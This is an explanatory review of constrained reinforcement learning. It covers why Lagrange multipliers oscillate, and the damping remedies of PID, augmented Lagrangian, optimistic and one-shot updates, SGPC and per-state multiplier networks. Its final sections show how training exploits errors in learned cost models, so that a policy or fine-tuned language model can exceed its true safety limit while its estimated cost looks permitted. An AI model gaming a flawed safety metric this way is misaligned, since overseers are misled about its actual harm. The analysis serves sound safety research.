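The average does much better than the final value. Over those 100 outward-spiralling steps, the average of the variables is only about a quarter as far from the solution as the starting point. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, explain that this is what the standard theory guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning: the average over training converges, but the last iterate may not. (Even the guarantee for the average depends on suitable step sizes. In the example, with a fixed step size and no bounds on the variables, the growing spiral eventually ruins the average too.)

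Using the average means keeping every policy from training and choosing one at random for each episode. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) call this storage impractical for neural networks. Averaging the networks' parameters takes less storage but gives a different policy. Moskovitz and colleagues tried it on a problem with just two states, and it didn't converge.

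Li and colleagues argue that this matters for language models because developers deploy the last iterate. They classify Safe RLHF among the methods without a last-iterate guarantee. But their bilinear example leaves out the curvature added by the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the problem is closer to the original speed example, which settles if the steps are small. So the bilinear game shows why convergence needs a proof, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model under a cost limit has to oscillate.

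Single runs in simulation do swing widely. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-legged walker under a limit on its height. It could have satisfied both goals with a kneeling walk, which their own algorithm found. Under standard training, it instead alternated between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which failed the task. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several seeds, so published averages can hide oscillation. The choice of limits can hide it too. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in an existing benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, were extreme enough to avoid oscillation, because one objective dominates when a limit is close to the lowest or highest possible value.

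The problem also appears when the constraint has to be learned. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) adjusted a cost function to make the learner's behaviour costly while keeping the expert's average cost within a limit. When they used a Lagrange multiplier on a 7-by-7 grid, the multiplier oscillated. The share of expert demonstrations that satisfied the learned constraint started high and then declined, although the final cost function was noisy but reasonable. The penalty method they used instead didn't have this decline.

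### When the best policy mixes two behaviours

The policy can oscillate even if it adapts perfectly to every multiplier. Suppose a robot has two behaviours to choose from. The safe one has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.3. The best policy behaves unsafely in 30% of episodes. If $p$ is the share of unsafe episodes, the Lagrangian is

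$$L(p, \lambda) = p - \lambda(p - 0.3) = (1 - \lambda)\,p + 0.3\lambda.$$

The robot does best by always behaving unsafely when the multiplier is below 1, and by never doing so when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the correct multiplier, every value of $p$ is equally good, so the robot has no reason to choose 0.3.

Suppose training finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round, and the multiplier's step size is 0.1. An unsafe round raises the multiplier by 0.07 and a safe round lowers it by 0.03. Starting from 0, the first 15 rounds are all unsafe and raise the multiplier to 1.05. After that, the policy switches between safe and unsafe, with about three unsafe rounds in every ten. The long-run average cost is 0.3, which meets the limit, but no single round's policy comes close to the best policy within that limit. If training stops after an unsafe round, the robot's cost is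 more than three times the limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues analyse a similar problem in which a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third location. Each of the two regions has a multiplier that rises when the robot spends too little time there. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available at each point, but it is never the only optimal policy when the multipliers are fixed. When they ran primal-dual training for 400,000 short episodes, the policy kept switching between deterministic behaviours.

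The policy also switched late. In one reported cycle, a multiplier passed the switching point of 1 at around episode 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about episode 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime. A policy trained in advance for every possible multiplier switched immediately. The relearning delay in ordinary primal-dual training therefore makes the violations larger than the flipping alone would.

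Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such problems to be widespread. An unconstrained problem always has a best policy with no randomness, but constrained problems often need randomness, and in those cases knowing the correct multiplier isn't enough to identify the right policy. The original speed example avoids this because its reward is curved, so the best speed changes gradually with the multiplier. The walker seems closer to the two-behaviour case, at least under standard training.

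### Why convergence proofs need a slow multiplier

If the policy has time to adapt fully before the multiplier changes much, relearning delays no longer cause trouble. Convergence proofs rely on this separation of timescales. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, require step sizes $\eta_\theta$ for the policy and $\eta_\lambda$ for the multiplier that satisfy

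$$\sum_k \eta_\theta(k) = \sum_k \eta_\lambda(k) = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \big(\eta_\theta(k)^2 + \eta_\lambda(k)^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_\lambda(k)}{\eta_\theta(k)} \to 0.$$

The infinite sums let both variables move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares lets random errors average out. The last condition makes the multiplier update more and more slowly relative to the policy. The proof can then treat the multiplier as constant while the policy converges, and the policy as converged when the multiplier moves. More recent proofs keep the same ordering, including those in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026).

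The step sizes $\eta_\theta(k) = k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta_\lambda(k) = 1/k$ meet the conditions. But with these, a constant violation of one unit from round 1,000 to round 2,000 raises the multiplier by only 0.69. If the multiplier is still far too low by then, the violations can last a very long time.

In the speed example, the multiplier has to rise from 0 to 4, and it rises by $\alpha$ times the accumulated excess cost. The accumulated excess must therefore total $4/\alpha$, which is 4 for $\alpha = 1$ and 40 for $\alpha = 0.1$. After the first crossing, time under the limit counts as negative excess. If harm during training matters, as it does when a physical robot learns by trial and error, a multiplier that changes slowly enough for the proof to apply may be too slow to use.

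A slow multiplier does not solve the two-behaviour problem either. The usual timescale argument assumes that the best policy changes smoothly as the multiplier changes, but in that example it jumps at 1, so the theorem of Tessler and colleagues does not contradict the counterexample of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, training converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint but may be only locally optimal.

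### The undamped runs on the four-legged robot

Stooke and colleagues observed either oscillation or overshoot followed by slow settling in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried with the plain update. Some of the clearest cases involve the four-legged Doggo. When they trained it on a button-pressing task, DoggoButton1, under cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 with a multiplier step size of 0.01, both the cost and the return oscillated.

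In tests on DoggoGoal2, a goal task with more hazards, the limit stayed at 50. Larger step sizes for the multiplier made the cost swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but also lowered the return.

This is compatible with the speed example, where a faster multiplier starts the swings, because the number of swings and their size can change in opposite directions. In the table, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 makes the speed oscillate but lowers its highest value from 4.47 to 3.35. If there is hardly any damping, as with the linear reward, the speed swings at every value of $\alpha$, and a faster multiplier only makes the swings smaller and shorter. Raising $\alpha$ from 9 to 100 there reduces the swings from 1.33 to 0.4 on either side of the limit, and the period from 2.1 to 0.6. DoggoGoal2 shows the same pattern, so Doggo's training probably has little damping of its own.

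Even when the cost oscillates less, the multiplier keeps swinging. In the linear example it still moves between 0 and 8, only faster. Stooke and colleagues saw something similar on DoggoButton1 when they compared multiplier step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1 under a cost limit of 200. The larger step size removed the cost oscillations, but the weight on cost in the policy update, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, kept jumping between its extremes during the first 500 updates. They attribute the lower return to these jumps, because the policy learns almost nothing about its task when nearly all the weight is on cost. They steadied the multiplier by adding a term proportional to the current violation, which let the policy learn from the reward in every update.

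The speed example doesn't reproduce this loss of return because it only adjusts a single number and doesn't involve learning a skill. Noise probably adds to the problem in real training, because a large step size also magnifies random errors in the measured cost. Giving each state its own multiplier doesn't avoid the instability. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a neural network to set these multipliers makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can wrongly penalize safe states close to hazards.

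## Update rules that damp the oscillation

The plain multiplier lags because it responds only to the sum of past violations. Most proposed remedies make the penalty respond to the current violation as well.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues took their remedy from control engineering. A PID controller combines an integral term, which the plain update already has, with a proportional and a derivative term. After each batch of episodes, their algorithm computes

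$$\Delta_k = \hat J_{C,k} - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad D_k = \max(0,\ \hat J_{C,k} - \hat J_{C,k-1}),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max(0,\ K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D D_k).$$

The designer chooses the three gains. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the plain update.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and three batches in a row cost 45, 35 and 25. With $K_I = 0.035$ alone, the multiplier goes 0.70, 1.05, 1.05, so it is still at its highest when the cost is back at the limit. Adding $K_P = 0.05$ changes the sequence to 1.70, 1.55, 1.05, so the penalty is strongest during the worst violation and weakens as the cost falls.

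In continuous time, the proportional term turns the multiplier's equation into $\dot\lambda = \alpha g + \beta \dot g$, where $\beta$ is the term's strength. The same substitution as before gives

$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\, \nabla g \nabla g^{\top}\big)\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x) \nabla g = 0.$$

The new matrix adds friction to movements that change the cost, and it never takes friction away. For the delivery robot, the characteristic equation becomes

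$$s^2 + (2 + \beta)s + \alpha = 0.$$

With $\alpha = 9$, the plain update made the speed swing around the limit. Setting $\beta = 4$ at the same $\alpha$ gives a double root at $-3$, which stops the swings. Each run in the table starts from a standstill, and times are measured from when the robot reaches the limit. The last column gives the excess over the speed limit, summed over the whole run.

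| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Highest speed | Time until the speed stays within 0.1 of the limit | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 3.86 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 4 | 3.49 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 20 | 3.17 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.86 | 59 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.66 | 114 | 40 |

The total excess can't fall below $4/\alpha$ for any $\beta$. The proportional term vanishes at the limit, so the integral has to supply the final multiplier of 4 on its own, and it can only reach that value by accumulating violations. With a slow multiplier, the proportional term therefore replaces a large violation with a smaller one that lasts about twice as long. A purely proportional multiplier would be worse. It penalizes the robot only during a violation, so with $\beta = 4$ the robot would drive at 3.67 forever.

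The damping from the proportional term doesn't depend on the shape of the reward. With the linear reward $4x$, the plain update at $\alpha = 9$ oscillates forever, and adding the proportional term with $\beta = 6$ stops the oscillation.

The derivative term acts earlier, while the cost is still under the limit but rising. If its strength is 1 and there is no proportional term, the robot's speed is rising only half as fast when it reaches the limit. But the term also acts like extra mass in the equation, which makes the existing friction less effective, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. Their algorithm applies the term only when the cost is rising, so it doesn't slow a policy that is returning to the limit.

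### What damping did in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues first added a proportional term to the oscillating runs on DoggoButton1. With $K_P = 1$, the swings in cost and return died down under all four cost limits, from 50 to 200.

They then varied $K_I$ widely on DoggoGoal2, with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 or 1. The proportional term reduced most oscillations to the noise level for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1. So a broad range of settings gave both a steady cost and a good return, which was not the case with the plain update.

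To measure this trade-off, they summed the violations over each training run and compared the total with the final return, averaging four runs per setting. On DoggoGoal2, adding the proportional term produced combinations of high return and low total violation that no setting without it achieved. It also reduced the total violation on DoggoButton1 and on two tasks with simpler robots, again for $K_I$ below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominates and the proportional term makes little difference.

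The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. On the basic goal task, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 partway through training. With the derivative term, the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually, which would give a person monitoring a real system more time to step in. Because measured costs are noisy, the researchers smoothed both new terms and compared each cost with the one from 15 updates earlier.

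Their algorithm also divides the policy update by $1 + \lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise make the update large and could destabilize learning. They rescaled the plain version in the same way, so the rescaling doesn't explain the PID version's advantage.

The gains also depend on the units of reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the correct multiplier is too, and all the gains have to change. Stooke and colleagues fixed this by scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. On the basic goal task, training then looked almost the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

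They tuned the gains by hand, and results with untuned gains are less impressive. In their study of SGPC (November 2026), Liu and colleagues ran PID versions of two off-policy algorithms, SAC and the related TD3, with the default settings of a public code library. Compared with plain SAC-Lagrangian, the PID version had a lower average cost on four of eight tasks and a higher one on the other four. With TD3, the cost was lower on five tasks and higher on three. This fits with Spoor and colleagues' finding that no update rule performs best at every limit. The PID update can clearly stop oscillations, but practitioners who use it without tuning shouldn't expect a safer policy.

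### The augmented Lagrangian

An older way to add friction is to put a quadratic penalty on violations into the objective itself. For a constraint $g(x) \le 0$ and an objective $f$ to minimize, the augmented Lagrangian is

$$L_c(x, \lambda) = f(x) + \frac{1}{2c}\Big(\max\big(0,\ \lambda + c\,g(x)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big).$$

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian uses $\max(0, \lambda + c\,g(x))$ as the multiplier in place of $\lambda$. For the delivery robot with $\lambda = 4$ and $c = 4$, this effective multiplier is 6 at a speed of 3.5, 4 at the limit and 0 at a speed of 2. The penalty therefore increases as soon as the robot exceeds the limit, before $\lambda$ is updated.

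The sum $\lambda + c\,g$ has the form of an integral term plus a proportional term. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that for equality constraints, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method produce identical policies at every step if the proportional gain equals $c$ and the starting multipliers match. For inequality constraints, the paths can differ, but both methods have the same stable resting points.

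This gave the proportional-integral update the convergence theory it had lacked. It also showed that the extra term can do more than stop oscillations. Suppose the delivery robot's reward were $x^2$, so that each increase in speed adds more reward than the one before. The best permitted speed is still 3, and the matching multiplier is 6. But with the multiplier fixed at 6, the penalized reward is $x^2 - 6(x - 3)$, which is *lowest* at a speed of 3. The friction coefficient is $-2$, so the plain update drives the speed away from the solution in growing swings. A quadratic penalty with $c$ above 2 makes 3 the best speed again.

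Neural networks can have this kind of curvature because reward and cost are complicated functions of their parameters. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that with a large enough $c$ and small enough steps, every well-behaved local solution attracts nearby training runs. A large enough $c$ also removes the oscillations around the solution. But the required size of $c$ depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance.

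Choosing a huge value to be safe makes some directions converge much faster than others. The table's $\beta = 20$ row shows a mild case, where one part of the deviation decays at a rate of 21.6 and the other at 0.42. Getting within 0.01 of the limit therefore takes 7.1 units of time, compared with 2.3 for $\beta = 4$. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien instead suggest a standard schedule that starts with a moderate $c$ and raises it when violations stop shrinking.

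The equivalence also requires updating the multiplier after every gradient step. If the policy takes several steps between updates, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian, and the rest optimize the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch between multiplier updates, so the equivalence doesn't apply to their successful runs. For such training, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

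*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, July 2026) compared the augmented and standard forms in a fine-tuning experiment. A small language model had to rank ten text passages for a search query, preferring short ones. The constraint required the relevant passage to outscore each of the other nine by at least 3 points, and each training example had its own multiplier. The measure of ranking quality was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the relevant passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

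With the standard Lagrangian, quality was 0.711 at a multiplier step size of 1 and fell to 0.488 at a step size of 0.001. With the augmented Lagrangian, quality stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. This is probably because tiny steps don't raise the standard multipliers enough within one training run, whereas the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic term penalizes violations from the start.

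Varying the strength of the quadratic term from 1 to 1,000 changed the quality by less than 0.01, although the average length of the top three passages grew from 67 to 73 tokens. These findings all concern search results, and Hounie and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on their safety task. It would be useful to know whether the same robustness holds there, since the convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning require a slow multiplier.

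### Optimistic updates for language models

An optimistic update extrapolates the latest change in the constraint violation. It replaces the current violation $g_t$ in the plain update with $g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$. If violations are shrinking, the correction is negative and the multiplier grows more slowly. Summed over time, the corrections add a proportional term with the same gain as the integral term, so the optimistic update is a special case of PID control.

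Li and colleagues (February 2026) apply the idea to both the policy and the multiplier. Their algorithm keeps an actual version of each, marked with a hat, and a predicted version. In terms of a cost limit, one round goes like this:

1. Predict the policy: improve $\hat\pi_t$ using the previous predicted multiplier $\lambda_{t-1}$, and call the result $\pi_t$.
2. Predict the multiplier: $\lambda_t = \max\big(0,\ \hat\lambda_t + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_{t-1}) - d)\big)$.
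3. Update the actual policy: improve $\hat\pi_t$ again from the same starting point, this time using $\lambda_t$, to get $\hat\pi_{t+1}$.
4. Update the actual multiplier: $\hat\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \hat\lambda_t + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_t) - d)\big)$.

In the bilinear game, 100 of these updates with a step size of 0.1 bring the variables about 39% closer to the solution, while plain updates with the same step size spiral away from it.

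Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges geometrically to the best permitted policy and its multiplier. The proof covers an idealized setting in which the policy can be any probability distribution over responses and each update is exact. It also assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin, that scores are bounded, and that the original model gives every response at least some minimum positive probability.

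For a policy with parameters, such as a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. Its size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability of a response. That probability is extremely small for a text of several hundred words, so the guarantee may be too loose to be very informative about a real language model.

Their toy experiment adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference policy to the earlier problem with a safe and an unsafe behaviour. With large steps, plain updates never settled, while the optimistic ones converged.

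They also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They applied optimism only to the multiplier, so the tested algorithm differs from the one in the proofs. They chose large step sizes to make standard primal-dual training unstable. The optimistic version met the constraint and kept a competitive reward. In the final evaluation, it scored better than the standard version on both helpfulness and safety.

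That is reasonable evidence for using the optimistic update when the steps are too large, but it doesn't show an advantage over a standard run with sensible step sizes, which would be the more relevant comparison for someone who can tune them.

### Solving for the multiplier first

If the interplay between policy and multiplier causes the oscillation, another option is to find the multiplier before training the policy. This is possible in language-model fine-tuning because of the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\tau$ be the weight of that penalty, $r$ the reward and $c$ the cost. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy then has a known formula:

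$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multiplier alone,

$$D(\lambda) = \tau\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)}{\tau}\Big).$$

This function is convex, so simple gradient descent finds its minimum, and samples from the reference model are enough to estimate it. The policy then needs only one training run, with the multiplier held fixed. Li and colleagues credit this one-shot approach to a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues.

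The two-behaviour problem shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the reference policy chooses the safe and the unsafe behaviour equally often, and $\tau = 0.1$. The optimal policy is then unsafe in 50% of episodes at a multiplier of 1 and in 12% at 1.2. This share now falls smoothly as the multiplier rises, instead of jumping from 100% to 0, and a multiplier of about 1.085 gives the permitted 30%.

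A fixed multiplier can't oscillate, but training can't correct it if it is wrong. In this example, a multiplier that is 0.1 too low raises the unsafe share from 30% to 54%. Li and colleagues object that the formula describes an ideal policy that a real network may be unable to match. The trained network's average cost can then miss the limit even if the multiplier was calculated correctly.

They also describe a compromise, which is to train the policy almost to completion with one multiplier, then adjust the multiplier and train again. This keeps the feedback, but each adjustment requires another long training run.

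### A second multiplier that keeps its value

Liu and colleagues focus on the stage when the policy is back under the limit and the ordinary multiplier starts to fall. Their safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC) adds a second multiplier, $\mu$, that never falls.

At each policy update, the algorithm takes the policy's current action $a$ in a sampled state and tries a number of small random changes to it. It picks the change $\Delta a$, which may be zero, that minimizes

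$$0.1\,\|\Delta a\|_1 + \max\big(0,\ Q_C(s, a + \Delta a) - d\big).$$

The correction $\Delta a$ shifts the policy's action towards a nearby one with a lower predicted violation. It is zero if the critic predicts that the current action is within the limit. Otherwise, an extra term in the loss pulls the policy towards the safer action with strength $\mu$, which rises in proportion to the average size of $\Delta a$. When the critic predicts that the policy is back within the limit, the pull disappears but $\mu$ keeps its value, so the pull returns at full strength the next time the policy is predicted to exceed the limit. The correction is applied only during training updates, and the robot still executes the policy's own actions.

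Liu and colleagues added SGPC to SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian and tested them on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. They trained five policies per task and ran each for 100 episodes. The table gives average return and average cost:

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC | TD3-Lagrangian | TD3 with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,201 / 5.0 |
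| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,998 / 15.6 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 827 / 0.7 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,851 / 11.7 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,926 / 0.8 |
| Goal, simple robot | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
| Goal, car | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
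| Button, simple robot | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 33.8 / 8.8 |

With SGPC, all sixteen average costs are under the limit, but the return fell on three tasks with SAC and on seven with TD3. Obeying the limit explains some of those losses, such as the one on HalfCheetah, where SAC-Lagrangian was far over it. It doesn't explain others, such as the drop from 2,540 to 2,201 on Ant, where TD3-Lagrangian was already within the limit.

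None of the sixteen costs is above 15.6, so SGPC also makes the policy settle well below the limit, in effect adding a margin that nobody chose. On the three navigation tasks, the best competitor whose average cost was within the limit earned 4% to 9% more reward than the better SGPC version, at roughly twice the safety cost. SGPC is therefore the worse choice on those tasks if the goal is to maximize reward within the cost limit, as it is in the constrained problem.

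Liu and colleagues also tested limits of 15 and 5, on four of the tasks. The last column below shows the highest return among the five competing methods that kept their average cost within the limit:

| Task and limit | SAC with SGPC | TD3 with SGPC | Best competitor within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 15 | 2,760 / 0.1 | 2,158 / 11.8 | 2,829 / 5.4 |
| Hopper, 15 | 1,138 / 3.3 | 1,071 / 0.3 | 1,355 / 4.6 |
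| Walker2d, 15 | 2,790 / 1.8 | 2,764 / 5.9 | 1,461 / 6.7 |
| Goal, 15 | 19.4 / 4.1 | 22.7 / 6.3 | 24.4 / 11.5 |
| Ant, 5 | 2,829 / 0.6 | 2,513 / 1.0 | 1,972 / 4.2 |
| Hopper, 5 | 1,046 / 0.0 | 1,059 / 0.5 | 698 / 2.0 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 2,601 / 0.1 | 2,718 / 2.3 | 1,287 / 3.4 |
| Goal, 5 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 22.1 / 3.0 | 22.8 / 3.4 |

SGPC is most useful at the tightest limit. On Hopper with a limit of 5, four of the five other methods had average costs between 33 and 390. With a limit of 15, another method got higher reward than SGPC on three of the four tasks.

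The pull towards safer actions seems to matter. Without that term, SAC's return on Walker2d dropped from 2,831 to 861 and its cost rose from 1.5 to 14. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version in which the multiplier $\mu$ can fall, so this doesn't prove that it has to keep its value.

The result for SAC on the goal task also looks fragile. The return of 25.6 came from trying 64 candidate actions per update. With 16, 256 or 1,024 candidates, the return was about 20 and the standard deviation about 10. A standard deviation that large is consistent with one run in five failing to learn the task, which could easily be due to luck.

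### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives the safety cost the same weight in every state, so a policy can be too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Some algorithms therefore train a network $\lambda_w(x)$ that outputs a separate multiplier for each state $x$. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) attributes these algorithms' stronger oscillations to the way networks learn.

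Such a network can forget hazards as well as penalize safe states near them. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and the network can lose the penalty that kept the policy away.

Gradient steps on the network's weights also change the multipliers by the wrong amounts. Suppose the network is $\lambda_w(x) = w\,\phi(x)$, with one weight $w$ and a fixed feature $\phi(x)$. A violation $v$ changes the weight by $\eta v \phi(x)$ and therefore the multiplier by $\eta v \phi(x)^2$. A state with $\phi = 2$ gets four times the correction of a state with $\phi = 1$ for the same violation.

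The proposed cure, called ALaM, has two parts. It adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, so the policy feels a violation before the network has caught up. And instead of pushing the weights along the gradient, it first calculates what the multiplier in each sampled state ought to be,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\ \lambda(x) + \rho\, F(x)\big),$$

and then trains the network to predict these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. Here $\rho$ is the strength of the quadratic penalty, and $F(x)$ measures whether the policy will stay safe from state $x$ onwards, with values above zero meaning that it won't.

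A proof shows that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and that any policy the process converges to is safe and optimal. In experiments, a version built on SAC outperformed existing methods in safety and return. The quadratic penalty alone, which an existing algorithm uses with a single multiplier, did little to stabilize a multiplier network and often lowered the return.

The choice of $F$ affects whether penalties can decrease. If $F$ is the expected number of future unsafe steps, it is never negative, so the target can only rise, much like $\mu$ in SGPC. Other measures are negative in safe states, which lets the multiplier decrease again.

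### A steady multiplier can enforce a wrong estimate

All of these rules control the cost used in training. In the earlier example, where the delivery robot's true cost was 10% higher than the cost it trained on, the robot drove at a speed of 3 and broke the limit. Changing the gains would alter how the robot reaches that speed, but it would still end up there.

The damped runs of Stooke and colleagues avoid this problem because the simulator counts every unsafe step and the multiplier responds to that count. Li and colleagues' language-model test has no such count. It used the same cost model to train the policy and to score it afterwards, so the better safety score shows that optimism helped enforce the cost model's judgement, but the responses could still be more harmful than the score indicates.

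SGPC relies on its critic even more directly, because it uses the critic's predictions to determine whether an action needs correcting. Liu and colleagues try to compensate for the critic's errors by subtracting the same average error in every state, which they estimate by comparing predictions with recently measured costs. If the critic overestimates the cost by 10 in open space and underestimates it by 10 beside a hazard, and the policy spends equal time in both, the average error is zero and nothing is subtracted. The predicted cost beside the hazard can then be within the limit when the true cost isn't, and $\mu$ has no effect there, however large it has grown.

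## How training exploits errors in the learned cost

A policy's estimated cost can be low because the policy is safe or because the estimate is wrong, and training favours the policy either way. When the estimates are imperfect, a policy whose estimated cost is at the limit therefore tends to have a true cost above it, even if the estimates are right on average.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

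Suppose ten candidate policies each have a true cost of 26, which exceeds the limit of 25. A network estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A policy looks permitted if its error is −1 or lower, which has a probability of 0.31. The probability that all ten look forbidden is 0.025, so the probability that at least one looks permitted is 0.975.

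The table shows how this depends on the number of candidates and the size of the errors:

| Candidates | Chance that one looks permitted, errors of 2 | Average lowest estimate | Chance that one looks permitted, errors of 0.5 | Average lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 26.0 | 0.02 | 26.0 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 22.9 | 0.21 | 25.2 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 21.0 | 0.90 | 24.7 |

A more accurate network helps a lot when there are few candidates, but a wider search undoes most of the improvement.

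Real candidates differ in cost, and the riskier ones often earn more reward. Suppose there is one candidate at each true cost from 21 to 30, reward rises with cost, and training picks the highest-reward candidate whose estimated cost is within the limit of 25. With exact estimates, it would pick the candidate with a true cost of 25. If the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2, the chosen candidate's true cost exceeds the limit 47% of the time. With ten candidates at each cost and the same errors, this rises to 99.8%, and the average true cost of the chosen candidate is 27.9. Nobody could detect these violations from the estimates, because the chosen candidate's estimated cost is always within the limit.

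Real training changes one policy gradually rather than choosing from a list of candidates. Similar policies have similar errors, so a thousand updates are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent candidates. The example shows the direction of the effect, but the effect can be much smaller in real cases.

### From one choice to a whole critic

The general rule is that the expected minimum of noisy estimates is at most the true minimum. If the true costs are $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and each error $\epsilon_i$ has a mean of zero, then

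$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i (c_i + \epsilon_i)\big] \le \min_i c_i.$$

To see why, let $j$ be the candidate with the lowest true cost. The minimum on the left never exceeds $c_j + \epsilon_j$, whose average is $c_j$. Wu and colleagues use this inequality to explain cost underestimation, and so does *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Both credit it to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

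A similar argument applies to primal-dual training, which trades reward against cost. At a multiplier $\lambda > 0$, training picks the candidate $k$ with the highest estimated value $r_i - \lambda(c_i + \epsilon_i)$. Let $j$ now be the candidate with the highest true value $r_i - \lambda c_i$. Candidate $k$ can't have a higher true value than $j$, so it can have a higher estimated value only if $\epsilon_k$ is smaller than $\epsilon_j$. The chosen candidate's error is therefore never larger than $j$'s, and its average is at most zero.

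When $\lambda = 0$, errors in the learned cost do not affect the choice. This kind of bias should therefore arise mainly when the limit restricts the policy, which is also when the policy ends up at the limit.

A cost critic can spread the error from state to state because its training target includes its own prediction for the next state and action. The policy chooses that action partly because its predicted cost is low, so the target tends to be too low. Once the critic has learned this target, its prediction becomes part of the target for the previous state.

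If selection lowers every target by $b$, the critic's total bias $B$ satisfies $B = b + \gamma B$, so

$$B = \frac{b}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bias grows to 100 times the error in a single target. In the goal task, a robot that uses its whole limit spends 2.5% of its time in hazards, so its discounted future cost averages about 2.5. Underestimating each target by 0.005 would lower the predicted cost by 0.5, or a fifth.

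New data helps correct these errors. When the robot tries an action whose cost the critic underestimates, the environment returns the true cost and the critic can learn from it. This correction is weaker in off-policy training because much of the data is old, so Wu and colleagues expect larger errors there.

Overestimates do less damage to safety, since a policy avoids actions with a high predicted cost. Gao and colleagues note that this avoidance also limits how far such errors spread. Cost models for language can also overestimate harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the cost model of Dai and colleagues because its comparison loss forces it to score one of two harmless responses as more harmful than the other. Avoiding harmless responses makes a language model less useful but doesn't put it over the cost limit.

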